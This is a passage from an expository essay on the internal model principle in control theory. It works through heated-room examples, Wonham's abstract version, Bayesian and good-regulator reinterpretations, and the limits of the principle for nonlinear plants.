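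Davison also proved that a robust controller exists for almost all plants, provided that there are at least as many independent inputs as regulated outputs and that the controller can measure those outputs. If either condition fails, no robust controller exists. One valve, for example, cannot hold two rooms at independent targets. The measurement condition matters more for distant variables, because it means that exact robust control of a distant variable requires measuring that variable but does not require a model of the path to it. If the unit in the cellar has a sensor only on the boiler, it cannot robustly hold the top-floor room at 20 °C, however good its simulation of the pipe, because a clogged radiator upstairs changes the room's temperature and the simulation would have to include the clog.

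### Why the copy is necessary

A unit with two sensors, one in the room and one on the computers, shows where the necessity comes from. Under a constant disturbance, suppose it settles at

*u* = −*Cx* − *Fd*

where *C* is its long-run response to one degree of steady error and *F* its long-run response to one unit of disturbance. Substituting this into the room's equation with *x′* = 0 gives

*x* = (1 − *bF*) *d* / (*a* + *bC*)

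The error can vanish in two ways. Feedforward sets *F* = 1/*b*, which makes the numerator zero, but only for that value of *b*. If *b* can lie anywhere in a range, however narrow, no fixed *F* keeps the numerator at zero, so the denominator, and therefore *C*, has to be infinite. An integrator achieves this. Its output grows for as long as the error lasts, so the output can't stay finite if a steady error remains. Once the error is gone, the output stays where it is.

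Combining a finite *C* with feedforward reduces the error but does not eliminate it. With a gain of 9 and the larger radiator, the error is about −0.009 instead of −0.1.

The formula also separates two sources of necessity that are easy to run together. If the unit has no sensor on the computers, *F* is zero, and only an infinite *C* can remove the error, even if the radiator never changes. A unit that sees nothing but the error thus needs the integrator in this room with or without robustness. Robustness matters because it closes the other way out, by making a perfect reading of the disturbance insufficient. (Wonham has proved counterparts of both facts for systems made of plain sets and functions.)

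Laakkonen's proof covers any number of inputs and outputs. It begins with a formula for all the plants that a given controller stabilises and requires the error to die away in every one of them. For a single input and output, the condition that comes out is

*θ* = *A* + *BC*

where *θ* is the process that generates the target, *C* is now the whole controller, and *A* and *B* are both stable, so that their response to any steady swing is finite. A process that generates a persistent signal has an infinite response at that signal's frequency. The two sides can agree there only if *C* has an infinite response too. Laakkonen's argument for necessity uses only moving targets, so a robust controller needs the internal model even if nothing ever disturbs the plant. In the reverse case, with disturbances but no targets to track, Laakkonen notes that the condition may demand too much.

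### Disturbances that swing or climb

When a sinusoid enters a stable linear system, the system settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with a different height and timing. The formula for the constant case then carries over almost unchanged. If the disturbance swings at *ω* radians per hour, the height of the temperature's swing, as a fraction of the disturbance's, is

|1 − *bF*(*iω*)| / |*iω* + *a* + *bC*(*iω*)|

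where *C*(*iω*) and *F*(*iω*) are complex numbers that record how the controller changes the height and timing of a swing at that frequency. A constant is the case *ω* = 0. By the same reasoning as before, a controller that has to work for a range of *b* must have an infinite response at *ω*.

The integrator has an infinite response only at zero. Suppose the heat from the computers rises and falls smoothly every 75 minutes, which makes *ω* about 5. Proportional feedback alone lets the room's temperature swing by 0.09 degrees to either side. Adding the integrator makes it slightly worse, 0.1 degrees. What the unit needs is an oscillator that keeps swinging at the right frequency when the error is zero and swings harder and harder if an error pushes it at that frequency:

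*z*₁*′* = 5*z*₂,  *z*₂*′* = −5*z*₁ + *x*,  *u* = −9*x* − 25*z*₂

When *x* = 0, the first two equations are those of the exosystem. As with the integrator, the error goes to zero for every *b* > 0 with *a* + 9*b* > 0. Wang, Chu and Tsao, in *An Analysis and Synthesis of Internal Model Principle Type Controllers*, build such an oscillator for machines that must reject vibrations, by putting positive feedback around a filter that blocks one frequency.

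The copy's frequency has to be exact. If the computers' true frequency is 1% higher than the oscillator's, the temperature keeps swinging by 0.004 degrees. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) regard this need for calibration as the theory's bottleneck and as an unrealistic demand in practice. They attribute the success of integral control to its not needing calibration, since "stays constant" has no frequency that could be wrong. They are right about exact regulation, but approximate regulation tolerates some mismatch. A 1% mistake still leaves less than a twentieth of the error that proportional feedback leaves. Even a plain integrator, which is the wrong model for a daily swing in the heat, reduces the error to about 0.01 degrees, a tenth of what proportional feedback would leave, when the swing is slow compared with the room's own response. So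 we cannot conclude from the theorem that a controller with small errors contains an oscillator.

A steadily rising target, or ramp, needs a different copy from a constant one. Żak (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle*, works through the plant *x′* = −2*x* + *u*. If the target is constant, a controller whose output is the integral of the error brings the error to zero. If the target rises by one unit per unit of time, the same controller leaves *x* lagging and the error settles at two units. A ramp is the integral of a constant, so its copy consists of two integrators in a row. But when Żak uses the second integral of the error alone as the input, the error grows without limit because the loop is unstable. Using the sum of the first and second integrals makes the loop stable, and the error goes to zero. The copy is necessary but not sufficient, because the rest of the controller must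 also keep the loop stable.

A controller needs one oscillator for each frequency in a disturbance. In *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) study repeating signals with sharp corners, which matter for disk drives and robot arms. Such a signal contains infinitely many frequencies, so tracking it robustly and exactly takes a controller with infinitely many oscillators.

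### Why several rooms need several copies

Now suppose the building has two rooms to regulate, each with its own valve, and the owner wants both one degree warmer. In the long run, each unit of valve opening warms its own room by one degree, so the valves need extra openings of (1, 1). A single integrator could provide them if its output went equally to both valves.

If the boiler later loses half its power, the valves need (2, 2), and the integrator can still provide that by doubling its output. But if only the second radiator loses half its power, the valves need (1, 2), and a single integrator that feeds both valves equally cannot produce this pair. With two integrators, the controller can produce any pair. There is only one kind of signal to copy, a constant, but a controller that has to tolerate arbitrary small changes in the plant needs one copy for each regulated output, which is what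 "suitably duplicated" means.

The number therefore depends on what can go wrong. Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, worked out the minimum for a controller that has to tolerate only a given class of plants. For a plant with equally many inputs and outputs, and a target whose component at frequency *ω* is the vector *r*, the smallest number of copies at that frequency is

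*σ* = dim span { *P*(*iω*)⁻¹ *r* }

where *P* runs over all the plants in the class. Each *P*(*iω*)⁻¹ *r* is the input that one particular plant would require, and *σ* counts the independent directions among these inputs. In the two-room building, (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie in one direction, so a weak boiler calls for one copy. Adding (1, 2) brings the number to two. In a building with ten rooms where just one known component might fail, there are only two possible plants and so at most two directions, and the controller can manage with two copies instead of ten.

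Laakkonen and Paunonen tested the idea on a laboratory process with five water tanks whose valve positions were unknown. A controller with fewer than the full number of copies regulated the water whatever the positions were. An earlier design by other researchers had to handle a finite list of plants and also small changes in any direction around each of them, so it needed the full number. The size of the internal model thus depends on the variety of changes the controller has to withstand, not on how complicated the plant is.

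### What the controller copies

The internal model does not describe the plant. The integrator that holds the room at 20 °C could just as well hold the level of a tank or the speed of a car. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that designers use knowledge of the plant to stabilise the loop and shape its response, while the model the theorem requires is of the exosystem.

Stabilising a plant can require little knowledge of it. Laakkonen and Paunonen regulate an already stable plant with the internal model alone, multiplied by a small gain. For one room and a constant disturbance, the designer has to know whether opening the valve eventually makes the room warmer or colder, and choose a small enough gain. A longer pipe with more bends adds stages between the valve and the room, but the controller still needs only one integrator. However, a small gain corrects errors slowly. *The linear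 regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (2026) likewise describes cases in which the plant and internal model are stable without further help as fortunate and elegant, but says their performance may be limited.

Paunonen and Pohjolainen give a more extreme example, in which the plant is heat spreading along a rod. Describing the rod's condition takes infinitely many numbers, because every point has its own temperature. The controller acts at the boundary and measures the temperature at particular points. For constant targets and disturbances, the controller's internal model has two dimensions.

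A designer may include a model of the plant. The controller in KTH's chapter simulates the plant and the exosystem together, corrects the simulation using the measured error, and chooses the input from the simulated state. This comes close to a separate model, and the controller regulates the plant it simulates. But if one constant disturbance reaches several regulated rooms, the simulation normally includes it only once, and robustness against arbitrary small changes requires a copy for each room. A controller that simulates the whole building can therefore still fail after a small repair, while one with a plain integrator for each room continues to work.

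The copy also omits most facts about the disturbance. The oscillator for a 75-minute swing is the same whether the heat comes from computers, a laundry or the sun passing behind a row of towers. An engineer also cannot work out *d* from the integrator's state *z* without knowing *b*. Since *z* settles at *d*/(25*b*), a value of 0.04 could mean one bank of computers and a weak radiator, or two banks and a radiator twice as strong. The loop needs only the ratio of *d* to *b*, and the integrator settles according to that ratio without determining either value.

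Wonham introduces the principle with a passage by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described the nervous system as a machine that parallels external events and so predicts them. The integrator parallels an external event only in the sense that both stay constant, and it does not predict how a different valve position would affect the room. Wonham acknowledges this gap, writing that the principle represents only a "primitive 'intelligence'" and that adaptation and learning are still to be investigated.

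### A plant that never changes

Without the demand for robustness, the controller may not need a copy. In the simplest case, feedforward, the rule *u* = −*d* holds the room at its target with no memory or oscillator, as long as *b* is exactly 1. This works for constants, swings and ramps. The valve's movements still have the same shape as the disturbance, but that shape comes from the sensor on the computers, not from anything inside the unit.

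The same thing happens when the designer calculates a setting in advance. *Integral Feedback*, a page from an MIT control course, describes a controller that multiplies the desired output by a gain calculated from a model of the plant. The output settles at exactly the desired value if the model is right, but a slight mistake in the model leaves a persistent error. The page's remedy is to add a state that integrates the error, which makes the calculated gain unnecessary. This integrator is the internal model of the exosystem. A better model of the plant can also bring the output to the desired value, but only the integrator still does so when the plant changes.

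Sometimes the plant itself supplies the copy. If the room is perfectly insulated (*a* = 0), it keeps all the heat it receives, which makes it an integrator. If the computers are also off and the owner raises the target by two degrees, proportional feedback with a gain of 9 now brings the room exactly to the new target, because any remaining error would keep changing the temperature. Stanford's *Integral action*, a set of lecture slides, gives more realistic plants of this kind, such as a mass that a controller pushes into position. Żak's version of the theorem allows for them because it requires only that the target's dynamics appear somewhere in the controller and plant taken together.

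It matters once the plant can change. If the insulation begins to leak, with *a* = 0.1, the room is no longer a perfect integrator and stops about 0.02 degrees short of the new target. Even with perfect insulation, proportional feedback leaves an error of *d*/(9*b*) from the computers, because their heat enters the room in the same place as the radiator's.

González and Antsaklis (1989), in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*, state the general rule that the internal model is a property of the controller in robust problems and of the controller and plant connected in series in non-robust ones. They also prove that successful regulation always involves an internal model, even when the controller measures something other than the regulated variable. In that case, the model belongs to a mathematical relation between the regulated variable and the plant's output, and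 need not correspond to any component or signal path in the loop.

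## The principle for arbitrary systems and the assumptions it needs

The linear theorem depends on matrices and frequencies, so it does not cover a valve that can only be open or shut, or a control unit that runs a program. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976), Wonham proved a version for abstract automata, which step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Hepburn and Wonham extended the result to smooth nonlinear systems in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984). The version in Wonham's 2018 note uses only sets and functions. It does not assume linearity, but it needs other assumptions.

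### A unit that counts to three

Suppose the computers beside the top-floor room work in three eight-hour shifts. They are idle in shift 0, run at half load in shift 1 and at full load in shift 2, and then the cycle starts again. The control unit contains a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2, and each value puts the valve in the right position for the shift with the same number. If the room is at 20 °C, the counter advances by one at the end of the shift, going from 2 back to 0. If the room is too warm or too cold, the counter stays where it is. (Assume that the room responds well within a shift.)

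The table gives the next shift and the next value of the counter, in that order.

| Shift now | Counter at 0 | Counter at 1 | Counter at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (idle) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 1 (half load) | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 (full load) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The room is on target only when the two numbers match. If they start out different, the counter keeps its value until the shifts reach that value, which takes at most two steps, and the numbers match from then on. The rule comes from *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, where a pursuer on a ring of squares stays still until a moving target reaches it and then moves along with it.

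Let *q* be the state of the whole building, which in this example is a pair of shift and counter. Let α(*q*) be the building's next state, γ(*q*) the controller's part of *q*, and *K* the set of states in which the room is on target. Wonham makes four assumptions.

*Internal stability* means that each exosystem state has exactly one partner among the states of the whole building. From any starting state, the building eventually reaches these partner states and then moves between them as the exosystem changes state. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra and the rest of the system to "an attentive but passive audience". In the example, the partner states are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

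*Perfect regulation* means that all these final states lie in *K*.

*Error feedback* means that inside *K* the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The counter meets this condition because it always advances by one when the room is right. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* explains that the condition has this name because a controller driven by the error receives no input once the error is zero, and so seems to ignore its surroundings.

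*Detectability* means that someone watching only the controller could eventually work out which final state the building started in. In symbols, if *q* and *q′* are final states and γ(αⁿ(*q*)) = γ(αⁿ(*q′*)) for every *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, then *q* = *q′*.

From these assumptions Wonham proves that exactly one rule α_C describes the controller's steps on target:

α_C(γ(*q*)) = γ(α(*q*)) for every *q* in *K*

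On the final states, each step of this rule matches a step of the exosystem, and the controller has a different state for each exosystem state. The controller therefore contains a complete copy of the exosystem's dynamics. In the example, α_C adds one and starts again after 2.

The proof is short. We find α_C for a given controller state by taking any state in *K* that includes it, letting the building move one step, and reading off the new controller state. Error feedback ensures that every choice gives the same answer. If two different final states had the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence from both of them forever, which detectability rules out.

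The copy covers only what happens while the system is on target. The counter brings a cold room back to 20 °C by waiting, but α_C leaves this behavior out. Harwood's *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* treats this as a serious gap for anyone interested in agents, because steering means getting from bad states to good ones.

### Copies that depend on a sensor

The formal condition for error feedback is weaker than its name suggests. For example, a register could replace the counter, and a sensor on the computers could overwrite the register with the next shift's number at the end of each shift. When the system is on target, the register's value matches the current shift's number, so its next value is still its present value plus one. The unit therefore meets all four assumptions, even though the sensor drives it at every step.

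Thobani makes this objection with a bicycle. The front suspension spring is the controller, the ground under the wheel is the exosystem, and regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani assumes that the changes in the ground's height halve at each step and stop once they are small. The spring's length and its rate of change then match the ground's height and slope one to one, and the system meets Wonham's assumptions. But the spring only reacts to the ground beneath it, and nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to simulate the ground ahead.

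Wonham's second claim, that robust perfect regulation implies error feedback and hence an internal model, deals with part of this problem. To see why, suppose an electrician may have wired the valve in any of three ways, so that the right value of the counter is the shift number, that number plus one, or that number plus two (starting again after 2). The original counter regulates the room under all three wirings, because it waits while the temperature is wrong and advances while the temperature is right, but the register with the sensor works under only one.

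Any unit that works under all three wirings has to behave like the counter. When its state is 1 and the room is on target, the computers may be idle, half loaded or fully loaded, depending on the wiring. The next state has to be 2 in every case, so it can't depend on the load.

In Wonham's general argument, the parameters of the exosystem, plant and controller vary independently, and internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability hold for every combination. The crucial assumption is that the variation is *rich*, meaning that it takes the exosystem and the plant each through all of their states while the controller's state stays the same. The controller's next state also stays the same throughout, so it doesn't depend on the state of either. These changes cover a much larger range than the small ones in the linear theorem. But as in that theorem, the exosystem always follows the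 same rule, and changing the parameters only moves it to a different point in its motion.

Thobani considers also requiring that the exosystem not affect the controller during perfect regulation. This would exclude the spring, but Thobani argues that it would still let in systems that model nothing, such as a radioactive rock on a beach. In Harwood's simplified telling, high and low waves alternate every hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock that shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. The rock's position and clock together determine the height of the present wave, so the rock counts as a model of the sea once its states are suitably grouped.

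In Thobani's version, the clock has infinitely many states, so Thobani argues that reading off the wave height would require an infinitely long list. That objection fails for Harwood's version, where the list has four entries. The other objection, that the rock does nothing with the match, applies to both versions. Thobani therefore proposes that a real model must make predictions that a controller or a person can use to succeed at a task. The three-shift counter arguably meets this requirement, since it sets the valve for the coming shift before the load changes.

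Harwood adds that a match of this kind need not involve a causal link. A clock in Aberystwyth and a clock in Brighton match perfectly as long as both are right, but breaking one doesn't affect the other.

### What detectability adds

Suppose the owner accepts any temperature between 17 and 23 °C, and a valve stuck half open keeps the room in that range through all three shifts. The controller now has a single state. It still has a model of the shifts under a weaker definition, which *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) distils from the earlier literature. For systems without inputs, this definition requires a surjective map from the modelled system to the model, one that reaches every state of the model. Stepping the system and then applying the map must also give the same result as applying the map and then stepping the model.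 Sending all three shifts to the single state meets both conditions.

The definition excludes some controllers. A controller that alternates between two states cannot model a cycle of three shifts, because two of the shifts would have to share a state while the shifts that follow them would not. It could model a cycle of four shifts by tracking whether the shift's number is odd or even.

Wonham's theorem does not apply to the stuck valve because the valve fails the detectability assumption. Someone watching the valve would see the same thing whichever shift came first. The other three assumptions hold.

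Harwood thinks of detectability more as a choice of how to describe the world than as a condition on the controller. If the difference between two states never affects the controller, the theorist can merge them. Wonham allows this too, by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor". For the stuck valve, all three shifts merge into one, and the controller becomes a faithful copy of an exosystem that never changes. So the theorem can apply to a controller that doesn't respond to the computers at all, if the description also leaves them out.

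The conclusion also comes mostly from the detectability assumption. If every final state has its own controller state, an observer can tell the final states apart at once, so a faithful copy implies detectability. Given error feedback, a faithful copy and detectability are equivalent. The proof adds that if the controller's whole future reveals which state the exosystem is in, then the controller's present state already does.

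### Where the assumptions fail

Baltieri and colleagues rebuild the argument without detectability and state each remaining assumption separately. They first assume that the environment, their name for the exosystem, runs by itself, that the plant responds to the environment and the controller, that the controller sees the plant's complete state, and that nothing happens at random. Virgo and colleagues point out that requiring a full view of the plant already limits how far the result applies to embodied agents.

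The next assumption, regulation, is that the whole system eventually enters a set of good states and stays there, wherever it starts. The one after that, autonomy, is Wonham's error feedback applied to the states that the system settles into. Together, these assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is almost immediate, because once the controller runs by itself, a map that keeps the controller's state and discards everything else respects the dynamics. Baltieri and colleagues stress that this map exists in a theorist's description of the system, and contrast it with a model that is a mechanism inside the controller.

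Getting a model of the environment alone requires another assumption, from Hepburn and Wonham, that once the system has settled, each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. The environment's state then determines the whole system's state, and therefore the controller's.

An ordinary thermostat violates both autonomy and this last assumption. Suppose it has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C in constant cold weather. The room warms by one degree per step while the heating is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 24 °C and on when it falls to 20 °C. From any start, thermostat and room settle into a loop of eight states:

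on at 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C; off at 24, 23, 22 and 21 °C

Regulation is perfect by the owner's standard, but the thermostat isn't autonomous, because its present state doesn't determine its next one. If it is on at 22 °C, it will stay on at the next step, but if it is on at 23 °C, it will turn off. Both temperatures are on target, so the thermostat needs its sensor even when there is no error to correct.

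Baltieri and colleagues give a broader example of this failure, in which a controller uses error feedback to stay within a margin around its target under noise. To stay within that margin, it must respond to the noise. Shrinking the margin to zero doesn't help, because random gusts through a window would then push the room off target and regulation would fail.

Harwood raises the related problem that in many real control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero, so the controller keeps correcting. Treating small errors as zero and an almost autonomous controller as autonomous may not work in a chaotic system, where the neglected differences can grow until they matter.

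The thermostat also violates the assumption that the environment fixes everything else, because the weather has one state while the thermostat and room go through eight. Even the three-shift unit violates this assumption if someone adds a light that flashes in every other shift. Each load then occurs both with and without the light, though the counter inside the unit is still as good a copy as before.

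Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. It makes sense for the linear theorem, because the effect of a stable linear loop's initial state dies out and the exosystem eventually determines the loop's whole state. It makes less sense for systems with lasting memories. If a controller stores anything that the environment's present state does not determine, the same environment state can occur with several controller states.

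Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) avoid assuming autonomy in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* by starting from prediction. They call a robot's internal system *surpriseless* if any two sequences of motor commands that lead to the same internal state also lead to the same sensor reading. They prove that the system is surpriseless exactly when there is a *bisimulation* between robot and environment, which means that their states can be paired so that paired states give the same reading and stay paired under every command. A robot that stored every command it had issued would also be surpriseless, because two different sequences would never lead to the same internal state. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that robot and environment together can get from any state to any other, which is impossible with a log that only grows.

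This result assumes perfect prediction, so it does not show that control needs a model. The thermostat fails the test in every cycle, because its "on" state occurs with readings from 20 to 23 °C, but it still controls the temperature.

### Beliefs that ignore observations

Control theorists and cognitive scientists both use the term "internal model", but many cognitive scientists mean something Bayesian by it. In *Bayesian filtering*, a reasoner has a probability distribution over the hidden state of a changing world. At each step, it predicts how the world will change and corrects the prediction using a new observation. Baltieri and colleagues ask whether a controller with an internal model in Wonham's sense can also count as a Bayesian filter.

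They prove that it can, in a version of filtering that replaces probabilities with possibilities. A belief is then a set of states that the world might be in. Each controller state's belief is the set of all world states that the map sends to it. When the three-shift counter is at 1, its belief is that the computers are at half load. The belief of the valve that is stuck half open is always that the computers are idle, half loaded or fully loaded.

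This kind of filtering is minimal, because observations never change a belief. For example, one controller tracks only whether the current shift is odd or even in a cycle of four. In an even shift its belief is {0, 2}, and in the next it is {1, 3}. Observing that the shift is 0 should narrow the next belief to {1}. But in the model that the theorem attributes to the controller, shift 0 may lead to 1 or 3, so the next belief is still {1, 3}.

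The beliefs also never overlap, because the map sends each state of the world to only one controller state. Someone who narrows a list of suspects from three to two has overlapping beliefs, so this construction cannot describe even that simple reasoning. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorist's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

### A theorem for every good regulator

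Virgo and colleagues drop the assumptions of autonomy, a full view of the plant, and an environment that determines everything else. They still assume deterministic steps in discrete time, and say that an extension to random systems is not obvious.

The agent has a state *x*, which determines its action. The environment has a state *y*, which combines with the action to produce a new state *y′* and a sensor reading. The agent then moves to a new state *x′*, which depends on *x* and the reading. The observer specifies a good set *G* of pairs (*x*, *y*). Because *G* can restrict either half of the pair, the theorem covers both an animal that regulates its own body temperature and a thermostat that regulates the temperature of a room.

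The agent is a *good regulator* if there is a regulating set *R* inside *G* that contains at least one pair and is *forward-closed*, meaning that a system starting in *R* never leaves it. For the thermostat, the loop of eight states is such a set. The belief *B*(*x*) is again the set of environment states that occur with *x* in *R*. For the thermostat, *B*(on) = {20, 21, 22, 23} and *B*(off) = {21, 22, 23, 24}.

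By the theorem, *R* is a regulating set exactly when these beliefs change consistently, at least one of them is not empty, and every state that a belief allows is a good one. The main step of the proof is to show that the beliefs change consistently if *R* is forward-closed. Suppose the agent is in state *x* and *y* belongs to *B*(*x*), so that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. After one step the pair is (*x′*, *y′*), which is also in *R* because *R* is forward-closed, so *y′* belongs to *B*(*x′*). A careful reasoner who started from *B*(*x*) and knew the action and the sensor reading would consider possible only those *y′* that arise in this way, so all of them are in the new belief. The argument also works backwards, from consistent beliefs to a forward-closed set. The remaining conditions restate that *R* contains at least one pair and lies inside *G*.

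The thermostat's beliefs overlap and depend on observations, unlike those in the previous construction. Suppose its sensor distinguishes only "20 or below", "24 or above" and "in between". If the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C. A reading of "in between" leaves 21, 22 and 23, and the thermostat stays on. A reading of "24 or above" leaves only 24, and the thermostat switches off. But *B*(off) also contains 21, 22 and 23, so switching off loses information that a careful reasoner would keep. The definition allows this because a new belief must include every temperature the evidence leaves open but may also include others.

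The observer's choices affect the result. If the observer picks the thermostat's larger regulating set, which also includes starts just outside the usual loop, *B*(on) is 19 to 24 °C and *B*(off) is 20 to 25 °C. The observer also decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, and what counts as good. According to Virgo and colleagues, the patterns that make a reading possible are real features of the system, but the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem doesn't require the observer to choose the true environment as the agent's model, and a simpler one may be more useful.

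The theorem is general partly because its premise is weak. A good regulator needs only some starting point from which the system stays in *R*, and the system need not return to *R* if something knocks it out. In a deterministic description, a control unit that does nothing is a good regulator of a room with one perfectly balanced temperature, even if the slightest disturbance would make the room overheat or freeze. The theorem therefore applies to many systems that don't steer robustly as well as to those that do.

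The doorstop, with its single unchanging belief, shows how little the attributed model may contain. Its environment may be complicated, with people, draughts and a heavy door. The regulating set consists of the environment states in which the door is open and will stay open, and the belief is that the environment is in one of them. Keeping this belief counts as consistent updating because an environment in one of these states stays within the set. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking such a reading seriously. They also reject the conclusion Conant and Ashby drew from the original theorem, that designing a regulator must begin with building a model.

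At the other extreme they place a detective, who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. They expect the attributed model to reflect what the detective really knows, because the detective's state and the state of the world keep affecting each other. Most systems that interest them lie in between, including simple robots that rely partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave.

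The detective's case is different under these definitions. Suppose the butler, the cook or the gardener is guilty, and the good set allows the detective to accuse only the guilty one. If the regulating set pairs the detective's starting state with all three possibilities, the detective's first belief includes all three. The belief that goes with accusing the cook can contain only worlds in which the cook is guilty, so the detective's state must come to depend on who did it.

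But the observer may also pick a regulating set in which the cook is always guilty. Then a detective who accuses the cook without investigating is also a good regulator, and his belief about the culprit is as fixed as the doorstop's. To get a substantial model, the observer has to require that the agent succeed from the same starting state in many different worlds, which the definition of a good regulator doesn't require.

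## Nonlinear plants, unpredictable disturbances and delay

The linear internal model principle is the most definite result covered so far about what a controller contains. It assumes a linear plant, an exosystem whose dynamics the designer knows exactly, and an error that goes to zero. Steering something distant usually violates at least one of these assumptions, and distance also adds a delay between an action and its effect.

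### The input that the plant requires

Take a plant that obeys

*x′* = −*x*³ + *u*

and has to follow the target sin *t*. While it is on target, *x* = sin *t* and *x′* = cos *t*, so the input has to be

*u* = cos *t* + sin³ *t* = cos *t* + (3 sin *t* − sin 3*t*)/4

The last term oscillates at three times the target's frequency. A controller driven only by the error gets no input while the system is on target, so it has to generate this faster oscillation itself. An oscillator at the target's own frequency, with a linear output, can't do that, though it would be enough for the linear plant *x′* = −*x* + *u*, which needs the input cos *t* + sin *t*. With −*x*⁵ in place of −*x*³, the input would also contain sin 5*t*. The required model therefore depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. *Data-driven design of steady-state feedforward inputs for nonlinear systems under partial measurement*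 (2026) describes the same contrast between linear systems, for which a copy of the exosystem is enough, and nonlinear plants, which add distortions that the internal model must incorporate.

Isidori and Byrnes found the general condition in 1990, and *Minimal order controllers for nonlinear output regulation* (Weiss and Natarajan, 2015) restates it for small signals near an equilibrium. Let *w* be the exosystem's state. Under mild conditions on the plant, some controller brings the error to zero if and only if there are functions π(*w*) and γ(*w*) that satisfy the plant's equation and keep the error at zero. These functions give the plant's state and input during perfect tracking. In the example, *w*₁ = sin *t* and *w*₂ = cos *t*, so π(*w*) = *w*₁ and γ(*w*) = *w*₂ + *w*₁³. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that an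 error-driven controller contains an internal model of the required input γ(*w*).

An engineer can build this model in more than one way. Weiss and Natarajan prove that the controller needs no more state variables than the exosystem. Here that means a single oscillator whose output passes through a nonlinear read-out, *ξ*₂ + *ξ*₁³. The cubic term comes from the plant, so if wear changes the plant's term to −1.1*x*³, the read-out is wrong and an error remains. A pair of oscillators, one at the target's frequency and one three times as fast, can handle this change because it readjusts the height and timing of both oscillations until the error is gone. The designer of the pair must know that the nonlinearity is cubic, but not how strong it is. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) traces this approach to Jie Huang, whose design works when the required input is a polynomial in the exosystem's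 signals.

A more general construction feeds the controller's own output into a standard linear filter. According to Bin, Huang and colleagues, if the exosystem has *n* state variables, a filter with 2*n* + 2 state variables is enough for some continuous function of the filter's state to give the required input. Only that function is specific to the plant. The theorem shows only that the function exists, so designers approximate it or estimate it from data.

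In Davison's linear design, the engineer chooses the copies first and then stabilises the loop. Nonlinearity also disrupts this order. In a nonlinear loop of that kind, the signal the internal model has to produce depends on the stabiliser, and the stabiliser has to suit the internal model. Even someone who fully knew the plant and exosystem would therefore have no fixed template to look for inside the controller.

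### Small nonlinear changes

In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020) report that, for a broad class of nonlinear plants, a controller with finitely many state variables can always keep the error at zero if the plant is exactly as the designer assumed. They then prove that for some plants, no smooth controller of this kind keeps the error at zero under every small continuous change to the plant.

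Their counterexample is very simple. In the terms of the heated room, suppose the computers' load rises and falls as sin *t* and their heat is proportional to the load:

*x′* = sin *t* + *u*

One oscillator handles this. But suppose the heat isn't quite proportional, perhaps because the fans speed up at high load. The heat is then sin *t* + *q*, where *q* is a small continuous function of the exosystem's state. A suitable *q* can produce any sufficiently small mixture of a constant and the first *N* harmonics (swings at 1, 2, …, *N* times the basic frequency). To cancel all such mixtures, the controller must be able to produce a family of signals with 2*N* + 1 free numbers. A smooth system's only free numbers are the starting values of its state variables, one for each variable. Since *N* can be as large as we like, every finite controller fails for some *q*.

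The exosystem never changes in this argument, and the original plant is linear. Even so, arbitrarily small nonlinear changes to the plant can destroy the exactness that the linear theorem guarantees. Constant signals are an exception, because any function of a constant is constant, while a nonlinear function of a sine wave usually contains new frequencies. An integrator therefore still brings the error to zero after small smooth changes to a nonlinear plant, as long as the loop stays stable and the constant disturbance is small.

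The table gives the main results that Bin, Astolfi and Marconi list for controllers with a fixed internal model.

| Signals | Changes to the plant | What the controller can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Small and smooth, including nonlinear ones | Error goes to zero |
| Known frequencies | Coefficients of a linear plant | Error goes to zero |
| Known frequencies | Coefficients of a polynomial plant of fixed degree | Error goes to zero |
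| Periodic, with a known period | Small and smooth, including nonlinear ones | Chosen harmonics vanish from the error |
| General | Small, including nonlinear ones | Error stays below a chosen bound |

The impossibility proof doesn't cover controllers that switch abruptly or controllers with infinitely many state variables. In *repetitive control*, for example, the controller replays its input from the previous period, corrected by the error. *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) notes that such a delay is equivalent to an infinite number of oscillators. Yet the designer only has to know the signal's period. The infinite number of oscillators also weakens stability. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen, in *Robust Regulation of Infinite-Dimensional Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems*, find that even for linear plants a loop with infinitely many oscillators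 can't be exponentially stable, so no single rate of decay holds for all its deviations. A real device also has to approximate the infinite part, which may bring back a small error.

### Small errors without a copy

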